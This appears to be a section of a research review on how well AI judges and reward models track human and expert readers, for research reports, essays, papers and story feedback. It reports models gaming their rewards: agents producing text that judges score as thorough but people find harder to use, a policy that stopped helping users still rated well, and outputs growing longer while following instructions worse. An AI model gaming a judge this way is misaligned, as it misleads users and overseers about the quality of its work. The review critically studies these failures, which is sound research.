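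On DeepResearch Bench, the overall score rose by 2.5 to 5.0 points across two base models and two agent designs, but readability scores fell in all four cases, by 0.7 to 2.9 points. Zhu and colleagues suggest that deeper analysis and more citations require denser writing. Alternatively, the agent may have learned to produce text that GPT-5.2 rates as thorough but that is harder for people to use. Human readers could settle which explanation is right in a way that a judge's scores cannot.

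Human experts could help detect another weakness in the method. The part of the model that chooses criteria earns more reward when repeated reports on the same question reach the same conclusion. If all the heat-pump reports relied on the same manufacturer's press releases, they could agree and still be wrong. The researchers treat consistency as a sign of stability, not correctness. The reports' scores provide a separate reward, but those scores come from the model being trained.

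Lv and colleagues used human judgment much more. They collected preferences on 5,651 pairs of reports and used most of them to train a model that writes rubrics. These rubrics guided the training of research agents, with a large Qwen model as the judge. However, people rated only reports written before this training, and Gemini 2.5 Pro measured the improvement in the trained agents' reports.

The next table compares five versions of one agent. The middle column shows how often each kind of rubric picked the report people preferred in pairs held out from training.

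| Rubric used in training | Agreement with people | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| None (no reinforcement learning) | – | 41.8 |
| One general rubric written by people | 48.8% | 42.9 |
| Written by GPT-5 for each question | 60.8% | 43.4 |
| Written by a model that imitated GPT-5 | 59.6% | 43.4 |
| Written by a model trained on human preferences | 65.7% | 49.3 |

The rubrics that best matched human preferences produced by far the largest gain, 7.5 points, and neither the rubrics nor the reward came from Gemini. This makes it more plausible that people would also notice an improvement, but it does not show how much of the 7.5 points they would confirm. The best rubrics agreed with human preferences 5 points more than GPT-5's rubrics did but produced almost five times the gain in benchmark score, so the two measures do not rise in proportion. Agreement was also measured on reports written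 before this training.

A human check would have added less than 2% to the project's annotation time. The guidelines asked annotators to spend an average of 10 to 15 minutes on each pair, so with three people per pair, collecting the preferences would have taken about 2,800 to 4,200 hours. Having three of the same annotators compare the agent's reports from before and after training on all 100 DeepResearch Bench questions would have taken another 50 to 75 hours.

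## Writing agents: where judges and expert writers part

The experts who compared Meta's research plans could check whether each plan met its goal, and they found about the same gain as the AI judges did. Essays and stories contain fewer facts to check. Nobody can prove that a story's ending is weak the way a building engineer can show that a heat-pump report misread a field trial. Much of the quality of an essay or story is style, which experienced writers disagree about.

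A judge has to give a score anyway, and it may respond to features that often accompany good prose, such as striking images and polished sentences. A model in training can easily produce more of these, whether or not they suit the text. In the extreme case on Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 rated the creative writing of a policy that had stopped helping its users just below o3's.

### What judges miss in prose

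*Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) tested whether five frontier models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, could find phrases in literary passages that people had found novel and phrases that did not work in context. The models' F1 scores, which fall with both missed phrases and false alarms, were above 40 out of 100 for novel phrases but below 20 for those that did not work. A reward from such a judge would encourage unusual phrasing without reliably penalizing it when it fails.

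AI judgments of whole texts are also weak. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a judge's ratings of human-written stories with people's ratings on 11 qualities. Kendall's tau exceeded 0.30 for only one, elaboration, and was 0.01 for surprise. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested models on 1,800 pairs of texts with human-checked preferences. Standard reward models, which reach 95% on tests of correctness and safety, scored 42 points lower on these pairs, close to chance. Generative reward models, which give their verdict as text, did better, but the accuracy of both kinds varied widely between genres.

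### Judges that prefer model prose to expert prose

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a report from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed one section at a time from well-written computer-science papers and had a model write a replacement of similar length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. Without a rubric, judges preferred the model's section to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the writer and judge. A section counted as preferred only if it won in both presentation orders. The percentages fit 33 and 44 wins out of 52 sections from only 13 papers, so they are not precise.

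Giving the judge an ordinary rubric made the result worse. GPT-5.6 wrote instructions for producing a rubric for each paper, and with these rubrics the judge chose the model's section every time. The rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should convey, so they rewarded sections that summarized the whole paper. For example, an introduction to a heat-pump study would gain points for giving the exact efficiency of every test house, which a good author would save for the results section.

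In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) found a similar preference in older judges. They combined five collections of writing comparisons, four with expert labels and one with crowd votes. The table shows how often different systems picked the preferred text in four of the five collections. Guessing would give 50%.

| System | Human text against AI text | AI drafts and edited versions | Two human texts | Crowd votes on AI texts |
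|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 37.8% | 47.7% | 55.4% |
| o3 | 67.7% | 41.4% | 67.5% | 59.6% |
| Pangram, an AI detector | 100% | 56.5% | 47.3% | 48.4% |
| Reward model trained on expert edits | 99.8% | 72.6% | 67.3% | 51.0% |

The detector's perfect score in the first column means that the preferred text was the human one in every pair, so GPT-4o chose the AI text more than nine times out of ten. It also means that a model can score well in this column by recognizing human writing, without judging quality. The second and third columns are better tests, and the reward model trained on expert edits beat the detector by 16 and 20 points in them. Its training data included other examples from the collection used in the second column, which probably helped it there.

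That reward model predicted crowd votes no better than chance. Training on expert writers' preferences apparently did little to help it predict what the public likes.

### Ordinary readers and expert writers

An AI judge that prefers model prose may share the taste of ordinary readers. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the preferences of ordinary readers with those of expert writers. Writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing and three AI models each wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author. The human readers were 28 writers from those programmes, who never judged their own work, and 516 college graduates recruited online. None of them knew which excerpts came from a model.

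In one condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same instructions and sample passages as the human writers. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using that author's complete works. The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI text. The first two rows are calculated from the study's odds ratios.

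| AI text and question | Expert writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted: better written? | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted: closer to the author's style? | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned: better written? | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned: closer to the author's style? | 74% | 80% |

Online raters rated the models slightly better than the human writers on the quality of prompted text, while expert writers rated them much worse, a gap of about 30 points. The online raters also agreed with one another very little on quality (a kappa of 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the experts), so their average preference is a poor guide to what any one of them prefers.

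The experts' verdicts may partly reflect a dislike of text that sounds like AI. A detector identified 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-written, and the more confident it was about an excerpt, the less the experts liked it. It flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned excerpts, which the experts preferred to their colleagues' work. Cliché density explained about 16% of the link between detection and preference in the prompted excerpts, which leaves much of what put the experts off unidentified.

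This experiment used no reward training and did not report AI judges' scores to compare with the readers' choices. It supports judges in one respect, because a judge that prefers model prose is not always mistaken. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a blind *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three human readers marked Korean essays with a school rubric, and each gave all four models higher average totals than the students, by 9 to 31 points. But students are easier to outperform than published authors, and a school rubric may reward what models do well.

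### Fitting the rubric to human writing

Li and colleagues tried to correct their judge with a method they call expert-aligned rubrics. The method assumes that a good rubric should score an expert's section above a model's section written for the same place in the text. It needs no new human ratings because published writing already provides the expert examples.

The procedure adjusts the instructions for writing rubrics:

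1. For each paper, a model follows the current instructions and writes a rubric of four to six weighted criteria.
2. A judge scores the human section and the model's section on each criterion from 0 to 10, and a short program deducts points for missing the target length.
3. Another model, the optimizer, sees the average scores, the examples where the human section did worst, and the judge's brief reasons. It rewrites the instructions to widen the gap in favour of the human.
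4. After several rounds, the researchers keep the best version.

The optimizer never reads the papers or the sections and gets no results from the held-out papers. With eight papers for fitting and five held out, the average score for the human sections on the held-out papers rose from 3.4 to 5.0, and the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7, so about three quarters of the reversal came from the model's lower scores. The new instructions gave the most weight to keeping material in its proper section. One small detail from elsewhere in the paper limited a section to half marks on that criterion, and leaving such details out counted as good judgment.

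### What training on the fitted rubrics achieved

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B on 2,244 missing sections, with a much larger Qwen model as the training judge. After the first round, they fitted a second set of rubrics to the trained model's weaknesses, trained again on both sets, and fitted a third set for testing only. GPT-5.6 was the evaluation judge. The scores below are scaled so that the human originals get 10.

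| Rubrics | Base model | After one round | After two rounds | Claude 5.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set (both training rounds) | 8.1 | 11.0 | 11.3 | 9.4 |
| Second set (second training round) | 10.4 | 7.0 | 10.4 | 11.2 |
| Third set (testing only) | 8.4 | 8.4 | 9.6 | 9.6 |

After one round of training, scores rose 2.9 points on the rubrics used for the reward, fell 3.4 on the second set and did not change on the third. A developer who tested only with the first set would have reported a large gain, even with a judge from another company. After the second round, the gain was 3.2 points on the first set and 1.2 on the unseen third set. The 1.2 figure may understate the improvement, because the optimizer designed the third set to expose faults that remained in the trained model.

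Li and colleagues rank each system by its lowest score across the three sets, which puts their model (9.6) ahead of Claude 5.5 Opus (9.4). Claude's lowest score is on the first set, which their model had trained on. The two models tie on the third set.

They also trained models to continue stories and write Wikipedia sections, with one round of training for each task. The story score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, above every frontier model they tested, while the Wikipedia score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, far below GPT-5.6's 8.9. Each task used the same rubric for training and testing, so only the change of judge protected against circular evaluation.

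The story scores also failed to reflect an obvious difference in style. Training raised the average sentence length from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human originals, and made semicolons nearly ten times as common. When the researchers added a program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths and punctuation, the average sentence fell to 20 words, but the judge's rubric score stayed at 8.2.

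### Was the final test independent?

The rubrics learn to separate human from model text, so a high score may mean that a model writes well or only that its text lacks some patterns typical of models. Li and colleagues tested this by grouping human papers by quality. Human papers outscored GPT-5.6 by an average of 1.39 points in the best group, 0.95 in the middle group and 0.37 in the weakest. If the rubrics measured only human authorship, the lead should not have grown with quality.

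However, the quality ratings came from a language model, Muse Spark 1.1. The 13 papers used to fit the rubrics were the ones the same model had rated highest out of 400. For papers, "expert writing" therefore means published writing that an AI judge rated highly. The story and Wikipedia examples are more independent of the judge, because they were selected based on literary prizes and Wikipedia's own review process.

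The second set of rubrics gives another reason for doubt, because it scored eight of the ten models tested, including the untrained Qwen model, above the human originals. Those rubrics detected the faults of one trained model but did not identify expert writing in general.

The researchers also did their own blind comparison of texts from the trained and base models. They preferred the trained model's text 16 to 2 for sections of their own papers and 19 to 1 for stories. These margins are too large to be chance, although the 95% intervals for the trained model's win rate are wide (about 65% to 99% for papers and 75% to almost 100% for stories).

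A paper's authors are among the people best qualified to judge its missing introduction, but these authors had also designed the method. They knew the base model's habits well enough to describe them (miniature papers in one case, stale similes in the other), so they could probably often guess which text their method had produced. An author may also favour the version closer to the section they originally wrote.

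The comparison supports a real improvement over the base model. It cannot measure any gap between people and AI judges, because no judge's preferences on the same pairs are reported. People also did not compare the trained model with the human originals or with Claude, so only AI judges have ranked it above frontier models.

### Professional writers rank the judge's choices

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* used raters with no stake in the method. The researchers trained a reward model on AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited, assuming each edited version was better than the original. They then used the reward model to choose among revisions, without reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, and fine-tuned versions of both models produced 20 revisions of each draft.

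Nine professional writers, recruited through leading creative-writing programmes, ranked three versions of each text: the draft, the revision with the highest score, and a random revision that scored at least as well as the draft. Three writers ranked each set. The average ranks were 1.58 for the top-scoring revision, 2.09 for the random one and 2.26 for the draft, where 1 is best. Choosing the top-scoring revision over the random one therefore improved the average rank more than replacing the draft with the random one did.

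The reward model's order was the same every time, by design, and the writers agreed with it on 66% of pairs. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring version only 55% of the time when the two scores differed by half a point or less on the model's ten-point scale, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than 3 points. A professional reader would therefore barely notice a small gain in this score. As with any judge, the agreement might not hold after training on the score.

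### Training against a learned writing reward

In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning with a reward model that Tencent had trained on 200,000 human choices between texts. When this was the only reward, Qwen2.5-32B's texts grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average, and its accuracy at following instructions fell from 83.4% to 80.4%. Claude 4 Sonnet still rated its writing higher than before training. The RLMR method adds a check for broken instructions and lowers the reward of any text that fails to below its group's average.

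Human raters compared the resulting texts on 200 writing tasks. They preferred RLMR to the version trained only for writing quality in 45.5% of comparisons, and to a version trained on a plain average of the two rewards in 33.5%. The rest were ties or losses. The paper's abstract gives a 72.75% win rate, which equals 45.5% plus half of the remaining 54.5%. Counting the remaining comparisons as half-wins would be valid only if they were all ties.

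The human raters and the AI judge disagreed about the other two versions. Claude 4 Opus compared their answers with reference answers and gave more wins to the version trained only for writing quality (8.0%) than to the averaged one (6.4%), but the raters found the averaged one satisfactory more often. The raters did not assess the base model, so only AI judges measured the gain from training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two AI judges almost always preferred the trained writing models to the untrained one, but no people assessed those models.

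### When people and the reward score the same kind of feedback

Stahl and colleagues' study of story feedback allows a more direct comparison. Its three reward models, trained on human ratings, scored whether the feedback addressed the story's main problem (priority), whether it fitted that story (specificity) and whether following it would help (actionability).

Five native English speakers with writing or editing experience rated 600 pieces of feedback from four systems on the same qualities. The table shows how much the Gemma model gained from training, with their five-point ratings and the reward scores both converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

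| Quality | Gain by the reward models | Gain by human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | 19.7 | 0.3 |
| Specificity | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Actionability | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| **Average** | 11.2 | 2.6 |

The raters confirmed about a quarter of the average gain and almost none of the gain in priority. The reward scores cover all the test stories, while the human ratings cover only a sample, with 150 pieces of feedback per system. The two scales may also not match exactly. The base model already averaged 4.23 out of 5 for priority, but that left room for more than the observed gain of 0.01 points.

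The reward also ranked two trained models wrongly on priority. The model rewarded only for actionability got lower reward scores for priority than the model rewarded for all three qualities, but human raters scored it higher, at 4.45 compared with 4.24. They also rated its feedback the most constructive overall, at 4.01, compared with 3.69 for the other trained model and 3.55 for the base model.

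The three larger language models used as evaluation judges did better. Their pairwise choices ranked the two trained models, the base model and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same order as the human raters did. As with research reports, they were less reliable on single texts, where their majority verdict correlated with the human ratings of constructiveness at only 0.38.
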